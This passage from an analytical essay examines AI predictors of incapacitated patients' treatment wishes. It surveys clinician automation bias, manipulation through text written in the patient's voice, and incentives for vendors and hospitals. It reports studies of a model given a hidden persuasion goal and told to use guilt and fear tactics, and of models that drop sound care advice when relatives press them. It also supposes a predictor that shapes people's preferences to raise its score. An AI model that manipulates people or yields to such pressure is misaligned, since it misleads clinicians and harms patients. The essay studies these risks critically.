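This is a particular risk for AI descriptions of wishes, because the system may learn from the people who will later judge it. A P4 trained on Mrs. Doyle's medical record would learn from what her doctors had written about her. If it also used her son's answers to questions about her, its prediction might match his opinion because it was based on those answers. The physician could then mistake the son's opinion for two independent sources of evidence.

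People don't seem to discount agreement between AI sources when it doesn't make the advice more accurate. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw advice that combined several AI sources. They followed it more when the sources agreed, although the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% in both cases. The paper warns that such sources may agree because they share an underlying model, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence.

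People who agree with an AI's conclusion may also look less closely at how the system reached it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, cites earlier work that found this effect. A physician who already thinks Mrs. Doyle would refuse dialysis has less reason to open the list of emails behind the same prediction, and is less likely to discover that it relies on a joke she once made about hospitals.

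Information about accuracy can weaken the effect of earlier agreement on reliance. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 subjects learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. They then relied more on the model if its score was higher, and earlier agreement made no detectable difference overall. But the score came from cases they had just judged, and a physician using a preference predictor lacks that kind of information. Lu and Yin did not test whether a figure from somebody else's cases, like the 85% on the screen, would work as well.

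Not every study finds that agreement increases reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. During the first half of the experiment, the algorithm agreed with each participant in one, five or nine of ten hard cases. Afterwards, those who had seen nine agreements relied on it no more than those who had seen one. Without feedback, those who had seen five relied on it slightly more, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that people may find an algorithm redundant if it nearly always agrees with them and error-prone if it rarely does. Participants also saw the algorithm's probability for each defendant and had read that these probabilities were well calibrated, so they had less need to judge the algorithm by how often it agreed with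 them.

However, among participants who received no feedback, those who had seen the algorithm agree with them more often became more confident in their own predictions. When Fogliato and colleagues showed people the actual outcomes, this effect disappeared, and people relied on the algorithm less. The predictor's agreement could therefore mislead a physician even if it did not make her trust the predictor more. She might become surer of her own guess about Mrs. Doyle and decide that there was no need to telephone the sister.

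## Whether clinicians reject wrong AI advice and accept right advice

In experiments, physicians follow a good deal of wrong AI advice and disregard some right advice, and the same physicians often do both. Nearly all of this evidence comes from diagnostic tasks. No experiment has tested physicians with AI descriptions of patients' wishes, so any forecast about Mrs. Doyle's physician is an inference from other kinds of tasks.

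### Why people stop checking

A physician who is new to a system will probably check its output against the evidence. If the first few outputs are right, checking starts to feel like wasted effort, and she does it faster or skips it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think carefully about the information they have.

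Checking less is not always careless. Let t be the time that one check takes, e the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the chance that a check exposes a wrong output. On average, catching one error then takes

t / (e·d).

Suppose an AI system for reading scans is wrong 15% of the time, and a radiologist can recheck a scan in two minutes and notice 80% of the errors. She spends about 17 minutes on checks for each error she catches. Mrs. Doyle's physician could telephone the sister and read the emails behind the prediction, which might take 45 minutes and expose 30% of wrong predictions. At the same error rate, those checks would take about 17 hours for each error caught. The numbers are invented, but when a check is both slower and less conclusive, the time per error caught rises so quickly that a busy person won't make the check.

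Early successes make checking look even less worthwhile, because they lower the physician's estimate of the error rate, e. Suppose she reads a stated accuracy of 85% and gives it a weight of 20 cases. By the earlier formula, ten correct predictions in a row would raise her estimate of the accuracy to (17 + 10)/30, or 90%, and she would expect to spend 25 hours checking per error instead of 17. A heavy workload also makes checking look less worthwhile, because she has less time to spare. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews reporting that automation bias is more common under time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify.

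However, the evidence that early successes matter to physicians is mixed. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions in different orders. The order did not affect whether they accepted later suggestions. Perhaps a run of correct suggestions changes behaviour only when people know the suggestions were correct, as it did for the students Jones and colleagues tested.

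Mrs. Doyle's physician won't know whether the predictor's earlier predictions were right, but she may notice that nobody has complained. After 30 patients without a complaint, she may feel that the predictor has been right every time, even if nine of the 30 predictions were wrong.

It may also matter when the physician reads the screen. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. If the physician reads "75% probability she would decline dialysis" before she talks to the son, she may ask him whether he knows of any reason to doubt it, when she might otherwise have asked what his mother was like.

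People can also stop looking for things that a system has not mentioned. Van Zyl distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study of omissions in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

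The AI's prediction for Mrs. Doyle covers dialysis but not resuscitation, and her physician must settle both today. The physician could easily give all her attention to dialysis and decide about resuscitation by habit.

### Following wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in physicians is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had only simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,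 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Those figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so they overstate the harm from wrong advice if right advice helped. Suppose a very experienced radiologist would have rated 65% of the images correctly without advice. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the right ones would have raised it by the other 17. Every radiologist began with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't establish that this early run caused the later mistakes.

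Other research does suggest that wrong advice is worse than none. Liu and colleagues cite a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI was wrong. They report that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but they probably mean the odds, since a probability that starts above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

Sánchez objects that the error rate in the mammography experiment, 12 in 40 (30%), was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. However, that rate is about right for preference predictors. The Swiss predictor, with an accuracy of 70.6%, would be wrong about 29% of the time.

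At that error rate, a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the images correctly. If the reported percentages apply to the 40 test images, the very experienced group rated about 71% correctly overall and the inexperienced group about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists rarely rated an image correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and they also misrated a fifth of the images when it was right, so they trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

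*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used a display much more like Mrs. Doyle's. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented, text-only breast-imaging reports. A line under each report gave the AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage, with a short interpretation. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, one with an estimate that fitted the findings and one with an estimate that was badly off, usually by about 40 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case and then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up scan and routine screening.

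The ten residents early in their training made the right choice 77.3% of the time with a fitting estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. The rate hardly changed for the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Group | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (2023) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
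| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents (2026) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (2026) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' accuracy fell furthest on cancers that the AI rated low-risk. They made the correct decision 12 times out of 25 (48%) on these cancers, compared with 23 out of 25 (92%) when the AI's estimate was right.

Surprisingly, residents with a few years of training resisted wrong advice much better than very experienced radiologists had three years earlier. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. The residents read a written description of each lesion, so they could not overlook anything, and a trained reader who sees the features of a cancer next to a low risk estimate knows at once that something is wrong. The advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was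 right to 1 when it was wrong. Among early-stage residents, it fell only from 4 to 3, and they seem to have had some doubts but not enough knowledge to act on them.

The groups were small, and two radiologists had decided by consensus which answers were correct. Nobody made the same decisions without the AI, so here too the gap combines the help from good estimates with the harm from bad ones.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial with advice from a language model. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) or ignore them and use ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

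*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning quality, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians given flawed recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

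The average understates the effect of the errors, because three of the six recommendations contained no planted errors for anyone. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on their own cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average also includes people who never read the errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez points out, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect physicians from the errors. In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing the model's general accuracy together with a rating of each answer raised scores by 7.6 points.

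A general warning may be less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. If the same holds for predictions of patient wishes, a low accuracy figure in small type under a prediction would do little to keep clinicians from following it when it is wrong.

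Over-reliance also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians could read the tracings themselves, but they accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs.

Wrong advice from people can also mislead physicians. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A son who speaks with confidence might mislead Mrs. Doyle's physician just as badly. The experiments on AI advice don't measure how often physicians now accept relatives' wrong guesses, which we would need to know to judge whether the AI makes things worse.

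### A trial with no sign of copying

The largest trial that looked for copying in everyday practice found none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A third of the patients did not use the chatbot, and their specialists received only the patient's age and sex.

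The researchers expected physicians who copied the chatbot's assessments to write recognisably different notes. Using a random sample of 876 notes, they trained a program to tell those about chatbot patients from those about other patients, but it did little better than guessing. A separate comparison of the history, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also found no significant differences.

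This is useful evidence because the physicians were treating real patients and had no reason to think about AI errors. But the trial made copying difficult. The researchers had physicians read the report on the patient's own phone so that no one could paste it into the notes, and the physicians spent an average of 15 seconds on it.

The trial also included no deliberately wrong advice. Where experts could compare the chatbot with the physician, the two nearly always agreed. They disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the assessment, though many of the remaining notes were blank. If a chatbot suggests what the physician would have concluded anyway, her notes will look the same whether she thought the case through or simply accepted its diagnosis. Over-reliance shows in the notes only when the advice is wrong, and the trial had few such cases.

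The physicians' own answers suggest that the reports influenced them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Consultations were also 28.7% shorter. That may be because the chatbot had already taken the history or because physicians asked fewer questions once they had seen a plausible diagnosis, but the trial can't distinguish between the two.

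The absence of copying could also mean that physicians left good advice unused, if the chatbot's assessments really were better. Experts rated the chatbot's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and those in the physicians' notes at 2.49, though blank notes lowered the second figure.

### Ignoring right advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example of this. Fifty American physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access gained about 2 of the 18 points that separated unaided physicians from the model. The trial was small, and the true gain could have been as large as 8 points, but that is still less than half of the gap.

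Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked the model poor questions, held on to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but nobody tested these explanations. If poor questions were the reason, the trial provides little evidence about Mrs. Doyle's screen, where the prediction appears without anyone asking. GPT-4 is also an old model now. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 somewhat improved physicians' performance, and other work in which the benefit seemed larger when physicians had training or when the AI was part of a collaborative procedure.

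The experiment closest to Mrs. Doyle's case tested surrogates, not physicians. In August 2026, researchers reported results from 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. An AI system predicted the patients' wishes with 81.7% accuracy. Surrogates were right 55.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% with the AI's help. This gain of 6.7 percentage points was about a quarter of the 26.7 points they would have gained by adopting every prediction.

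The three percentages fit 60 predictions, or five for each pair. The AI would then have been correct on 49, surrogates alone on 33, and surrogates with help on 37. If those counts are right, the assisted surrogates gave a wrong answer in at least 12 (about a quarter) of the 49 cases where the AI was right.

The experiment is too small to settle much else. A net gain of four answers could be luck. Even if the AI led surrogates to correct four answers and spoil none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight. The AI may instead have led them to correct ten answers and spoil six, which would be much more worrying but give the same net gain. With 60 predictions, the 95% interval for the AI's own accuracy is roughly 70% to 89%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because five answers from one patient are not five independent tests. The unaided surrogates also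 did worse than the usual 68%, so they had more room than usual to improve.

Still, the result fits the confidence of the relatives whom Howard and colleagues interviewed, some of whom saw no need for a predictor.

For a physician to improve on a predictor, she has to correct more of its mistakes than she introduces. Let a be the predictor's accuracy on a yes-or-no wish, f the share of its wrong predictions that she overrules, and r the share of its right predictions that she overrules. She does better than someone who copies every prediction only if

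(1 − a)f > a·r.

The more accurate a predictor is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers by overruling it. If a predictor is 85% accurate and a physician overrules one in ten of its right predictions, she adds 8.5 errors per 100 predictions. To improve overall accuracy, she must correct more than 8.5 of the predictor's 15 errors, or about 57%. With the Swiss predictor's accuracy of 70.6%, she would need to correct only about 24%.

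The breast-imaging results give a rough idea of how often physicians might decide correctly with an AI's advice. If Mrs. Doyle's physician overruled right predictions as often as the early-stage residents answered wrongly when the AI was right, and overruled wrong predictions as often as they answered correctly when it was wrong, the physician's decisions would be right about 73% of the time with a system that is 85% accurate. At the advanced residents' rates, the figure would be about 90%. This calculation treats wrongly giving treatment and wrongly withholding it as equally bad.

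### From a scan to a wish

Mrs. Doyle's physician may not resemble the advanced residents, who had a description of the lesion and had learned what such lesions usually turn out to be. She has had no comparable training in judging Mrs. Doyle's wishes. Years in intensive care have taught her how patients with failing kidneys do on dialysis, which helps with the prognosis, but she has rarely found out whether her guesses about what they wanted were right. In judging what a patient wants, a senior physician may be in the same position as an early-stage resident, but more confident.

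A clinician who doubts an AI's description of a patient's wishes also has no image to check, as she would with a mammogram or a heart tracing. Sánchez suggests that this kind of checking explains why AI has helped more with finding tumours and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis. A clinician can inspect a marked spot on a scan in a moment, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, AI should have even more difficulty helping with patients' wishes, because even a physician with unlimited time could not complete the reasoning from the information in the room.

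The physician's closest equivalent to an image would be the patient's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a system that would retrieve them verbatim. An email in which Mrs. Doyle describes driving Frank to dialysis would let the physician check that the AI did not invent him, but it would not show whether two years of his treatment had made her unwilling to undergo a few weeks of her own.

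Some of the experiments' findings probably apply to AI descriptions of patient wishes. The residents saw a percentage beside a written account, much as Mrs. Doyle's physician does, and those without a firm opinion of their own moved towards the AI's answer. People who must choose quickly and cannot easily verify an answer have the same reasons to accept it whether it concerns a tumour or a patient's wishes. The physicians in Pakistan were free to ignore the AI, but most consulted it anyway, so making a predictor optional would not by itself prevent over-reliance.

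The physicians in these experiments generally faced the AI alone, whereas on the ward Mrs. Doyle's son can object. His objection could expose a wrong prediction or persuade the physician to abandon a right one, and with surrogate accuracy at 68%, both will happen. Clinicians may also be more guarded with patients as ill as Mrs. Doyle. In a survey by Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of emergency and intensive-care staff trusted AI for stable patients and 44% for critically ill ones. As the residents' confidence ratings show, though, clinicians can doubt an estimate without resisting it.

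AI advice can also influence a physician who neither follows nor rejects it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) arranged the possible treatments for each patient on a grid and separately counted the plans the AI had mentioned, the plans next to them, and all others. Decisions about dialysis also have similar alternatives. After reading that Mrs. Doyle would probably refuse dialysis, her physician might start it for three days and agree with the son to stop if she has not improved. A study that recorded only whether physicians gave the treatment would count this as ignoring the AI, even if the physician would not have set a limit without the prediction.

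## How a description of wishes can manipulate the people who read it

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or misleading a person's judgment. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups the main proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Text on a screen exerts little pressure by itself, so the first two matter more for AI descriptions of wishes.

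A useful test for manipulation is whether the text would influence the physician just as much if she knew exactly how the system had produced it. An honest error is not manipulation. If the screen gives a 75% probability that Mrs. Doyle would decline dialysis, but she would have accepted it, the physician still had a fair account of the uncertainty and could weigh it. Legitimate persuasion isn't manipulation either, because it can still convince a physician who examines it closely. A physician who reads a dated email about dialysis can ask what prompted it and whether it still applies, and may still find it convincing.

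A message can stir strong feeling without being manipulative. The encyclopedia gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which most people accept as fair. If Mrs. Doyle really wrote "Don't put me on it", her physician ought to be moved by it.

Many definitions of manipulation also require somebody who intends the influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason. A language model that makes up a touching detail may have no intention, in which case nobody has manipulated the physician under this definition, even though the detail misleads her as badly as if somebody had planted it.

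Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Suppose an invented memory of Frank persuades the physician to withhold dialysis, which Mrs. Doyle would have refused anyway. The outcome is right, but the physician relied on something false, and another invented detail could mislead her about the next patient.

### The patient's own voice

Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model may have only the "persuasive appearance" of speaking for the patient. Much of that appearance comes from wording the output as the patient's own speech. A son who says "I think she'd refuse" shows that he is guessing, and the physician can ask him why. When a model writes "Don't put me on it," nothing marks the sentence as a guess, so it reads as testimony from the one person entitled to decide.

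In 2025, Chris Pelkey's family played an Arizona court a video in which an AI likeness of him introduced itself as AI and spoke of forgiveness. The court was sentencing Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot Pelkey dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had imagined what he would say. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the judge said he "loved that AI" and referred to Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, more than the nine prosecutors had asked for.

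The state's Court of Appeals vacated the sentence in September 2026. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that telling the judge the video was artificial did not solve the problem, because the video still presented the sister's words as the victim's. Prosecutors have appealed to the state Supreme Court (KJZZ, *AI video of his victim played during trial*, 2026).

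So a professional decision-maker can know that a voice is artificial and still treat its words as the person's own. It is less clear whether the voice changed the sentence. The appeals court found that the judge had relied on the video but could not determine precisely how it affected the result, and nine relatives and friends had already spoken. The avatar's words were forgiving, so if the video lengthened the sentence, it presumably did so by increasing sympathy for Pelkey. The defence argued, plausibly, that the same words would have seemed less authentic if a relative had read them aloud, but nobody has tested this.

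Readers also trust fluent medical text that is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health forum and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. Then 96 lay people rated the trustworthiness of a mixture of replies on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written each one. Doctors' replies averaged 3.85, accurate AI answers 4.26 and low-accuracy AI answers 4.06. The difference between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' replies could be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that people trusted the two about equally.

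"Low accuracy" included answers the physicians found doubtful as well as ones they found wrong, and the doctors' forum posts were often hasty and ungrammatical. The raters were also only imagining themselves as patients. Still, they probably trusted poor answers because they lacked the knowledge to check them, and Mrs. Doyle's physician is in much the same position when reading about her patient's wishes.

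A description's tone may also help it persuade. CAPC, an American palliative-care organisation, summarises a study in which 72.4% of cancer patients preferred AI-written expressions of empathy to those of palliative physicians. The AI statements were uniformly positive, while the physicians' contained some negative feeling. But people can prefer a statement without believing it, and a comforting tone may suit a frightened patient better than it suits a question about whether to let someone die.

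Obvious emotional tactics may add less to an AI's persuasiveness than one would expect. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their view, or read one-sided information cards. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. In conversations about public policy, it used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

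A hospital that screened a P4's output for guilt and fear could therefore miss most of its influence. But the influence was weakest in the health experiments, where people chose between two invented food supplements. The model told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, while the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither model made a detectable difference to whether people spent money on the supplement or asked to consult a health adviser.

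No experiment has compared how physicians respond to the same prediction written as a percentage and in the patient's voice. The claim that the patient's voice influences them more therefore has only indirect support, from a court case and studies of other kinds of text.

### One record, two descriptions

A description can also mislead even when every detail in it is true. Suppose a P4 for Mrs. Doyle draws on four items in her record. One person asks it, "Would she want to depend on a machine to stay alive?" Another asks, "Would she accept a few weeks of dialysis for a chance of going home?"

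| Item in the record | Use in answering about dependence | Use in answering about going home |
|---|---|---|
| Email: dialysis "takes three of Frank's days and leaves him four" | Three days lost every week | Four good days every week |
| Doctor's note: she dreads a nursing home like her mother's | She fears dependence | She wants to be at home |
| Hip operation: she agreed to it but hated the rehabilitation | She hates being a patient | She accepts hard treatment |
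| Message: she has bought a hat for her granddaughter's wedding | Left out | She has plans for June |

The first question might produce, "I watched that machine take three days of Frank's week. I hated every hour of rehab, and I won't end up like my mother. Let me go." The second might produce, "Frank got four good days a week out of that machine. I got through my hip, and I've a hat to wear in June. Try it."

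Both passages could be right, because a woman who would refuse lifelong dialysis might well accept it for three weeks. But a physician deciding whether to give her three weeks of dialysis will be misled if she sees only the first passage, without the question that produced it. She has no reason to suspect that the second passage exists.

In this example the two questions differ in meaning, so the answers should differ. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, but sometimes it does. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, cites research in which politeness, punctuation and word choice affected language models' performance. Starke and Jox add that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who was for or against prolonging life depending on how the question was phrased. The research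 behind these objections predates current models, and none of it tested a P4.

The choice of material raises the same difficulty. Sharadin asks which emails and posts developers should include, and which of several reasonable models clinicians should then believe. If the wedding message is on a phone that nobody has unlocked, the second passage cannot include its most persuasive line.

A person's values seldom determine which option they would choose, so it is easy to write descriptions of their wishes that support opposite choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* had a language model argue for each option in everyday dilemmas from each of two competing values. In one dilemma, care for a friend was used both as a reason to attend her birthday party and as a reason to stay home, because overcommitting could strain the friendship. Human readers could usually tell which option and which value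 each reply was meant to express.

The researchers then asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would rather consult. The first shared the values that the participant had ranked highest in a questionnaire and recommended the option those values seemed to favour. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option. People chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second.

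A daughter who cares most about keeping the family together might therefore welcome an argument for stopping treatment if it appealed to that concern. But the experiment measured whom people wanted to ask, not whether they changed their minds. They may have wanted to hear the other side, which is a sensible use of an adviser. The preference for the opposing adviser also disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first.

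### People with an interest in the answer

A vendor wants a high accuracy figure, and can get one honestly by choosing an easy question, such as whether people would want treatment with almost no hope of regaining their minds. It can also choose among results. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and the vendor tests it on ten separate groups of 100 people. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a typical spread of

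√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 4.3 percentage points.

The best of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or roughly 82%. A vendor that advertises only the best group reports a real result, but a physician who reads "82%" has no way of knowing about the other nine groups.

Sharadin suggests that a system that developers reward only for accuracy could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict, as video platforms may do when their recommendations shape what viewers like. Such a system couldn't change the preferences of an unconscious patient, but it could influence a healthy person who talks to the P4 that would later predict her wishes. In the Singapore prototype, participants accepted nine recommendations that contradicted the choice they had just made. This supports the idea that such systems can influence preferences, but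 it doesn't show that any developer has trained one to do so.

A hospital also has an interest in the decision, because intensive care is expensive. It could change a recommendation without changing the prediction. The recommendation depends on c, defined earlier as how many times worse it is to wrongly withhold treatment than to wrongly give it. If the probability that Mrs. Doyle would decline dialysis is 75%, the system recommends dialysis when c is above 3 and recommends withholding it when c is below 3. An administrator who lowered c from 4 to 2 would change the recommendation from "Start dialysis" to "Do not start dialysis", and the physician would probably mistake the new recommendation for a fact about Mrs. Doyle.

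Hospitals already steer clinicians, sometimes for good reasons. ecancer reported a trial in which prompts to clinicians accounted for most of the improvement in how often they talked with cancer patients about serious illness. A clinician who receives such a prompt can see what she is being asked to do and can disagree, but she can't disagree with a changed value of c unless the hospital displays it.

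The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, for example that the patient valued quality of life over length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 to 5 for aggressiveness.

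Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the patient's statements changed the ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu reports this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift, but it is 13% to 27% on the paper's own index. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of the patient's statements on any model.

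A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since some patients need the same test whatever they value. The sizes of the shifts are rough, because there were two cases, each run once, and the models graded themselves. But the pattern is a reason to be wary of reassuring text. A sentence like "Because she values her independence, we recommend..." can appear above a recommendation that her values did not affect.

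Relatives can influence the output just by talking to the system. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, built 450 cases in which a parent, an adult child or a pet owner asks an AI adviser about someone else's care. Another model played the relative, asking neutral questions in some conversations and repeatedly requesting a clinically worse option in others. The facts about the patient stayed the same.

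The researchers counted cases that a model answered appropriately at first but got wrong within five exchanges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened in 34% of cases when the relative pressed for the worse option and in 4% when the relative was neutral. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 70% and 19%. An AI judge assessed the answers and may have exaggerated the difference. On a smaller sample, the AI judge found a gap of 47 percentage points, while two medical trainees found gaps of 20 and 17.

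In the cases about older people, the models gave way about as much to an adult child as to the patient. Substituted judgment requires them to give weight to the patient's wishes but not the child's. When an adult child pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the parent's own preferences, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where the advice first went wrong.

These models were giving general advice, not predicting wishes, and a relative would have less room to influence the prediction of a P4 with fixed data and a fixed question. The son would have more room if the P4 used his answers about his mother, and he could influence its prediction without being dishonest. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that Wales said the family's goal was "to make the judge cry", but she also said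 that the people making the video insisted that it be authentic.

The tests by Mishra and colleagues show that a user's preference can change AI advice in simulated conversations. The dangers from vendors and hospitals are hypothetical, because no hospital uses a preference predictor and there is no record of anyone rigging one.

### Relatives and physicians persuade too

A defender of predictors can reply that conversations about a patient's care have always involved persuasion. A son chooses which stories to tell about his mother, and a physician chooses how to describe dialysis. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", and a surgeon has to state one of these figures first.

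The best direct comparison gives the reply some support. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 189 emergency patients with advanced cancer to read advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. They measured how much each patient's score on a scale of care preferences changed afterwards. The average change differed from the clinician group's by 0.35 points for ChatGPT and 0.10 for DeepSeek, well within the 1.7-point difference the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

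The AI advice therefore influenced patients about as much as the clinician's did. We can't tell from the trial how large that influence was, because every patient received advice. The trial also treated a change in preferences as the goal, although a change is good only if patients understand their situation better afterwards. Unlike Mrs. Doyle, these patients could question what they read.

Even if people persuade as strongly as AI does, that doesn't excuse deliberate steering by AI. The encyclopedia compares unavoidable framing to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man who uses the crowding to push a job rival out the door still does something wrong. Steering by AI could also be worse than steering by people because of its scale, its hidden influence, or the apparent objectivity of its output.

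A single setting can shift the recommendations for many patients in the same direction. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a predictor for 1,000 patients a year, and 100 of them have a probability of refusal between 67% and 80%. Lowering c from 4 to 2 changes the recommendation for all 100 towards withholding treatment. A hundred sons and daughters would rarely all lean the same way, though physicians who trained in the same unit might. A hospital can correct one setting far more easily than it can correct physicians' habits, but only if somebody knows the setting is wrong.

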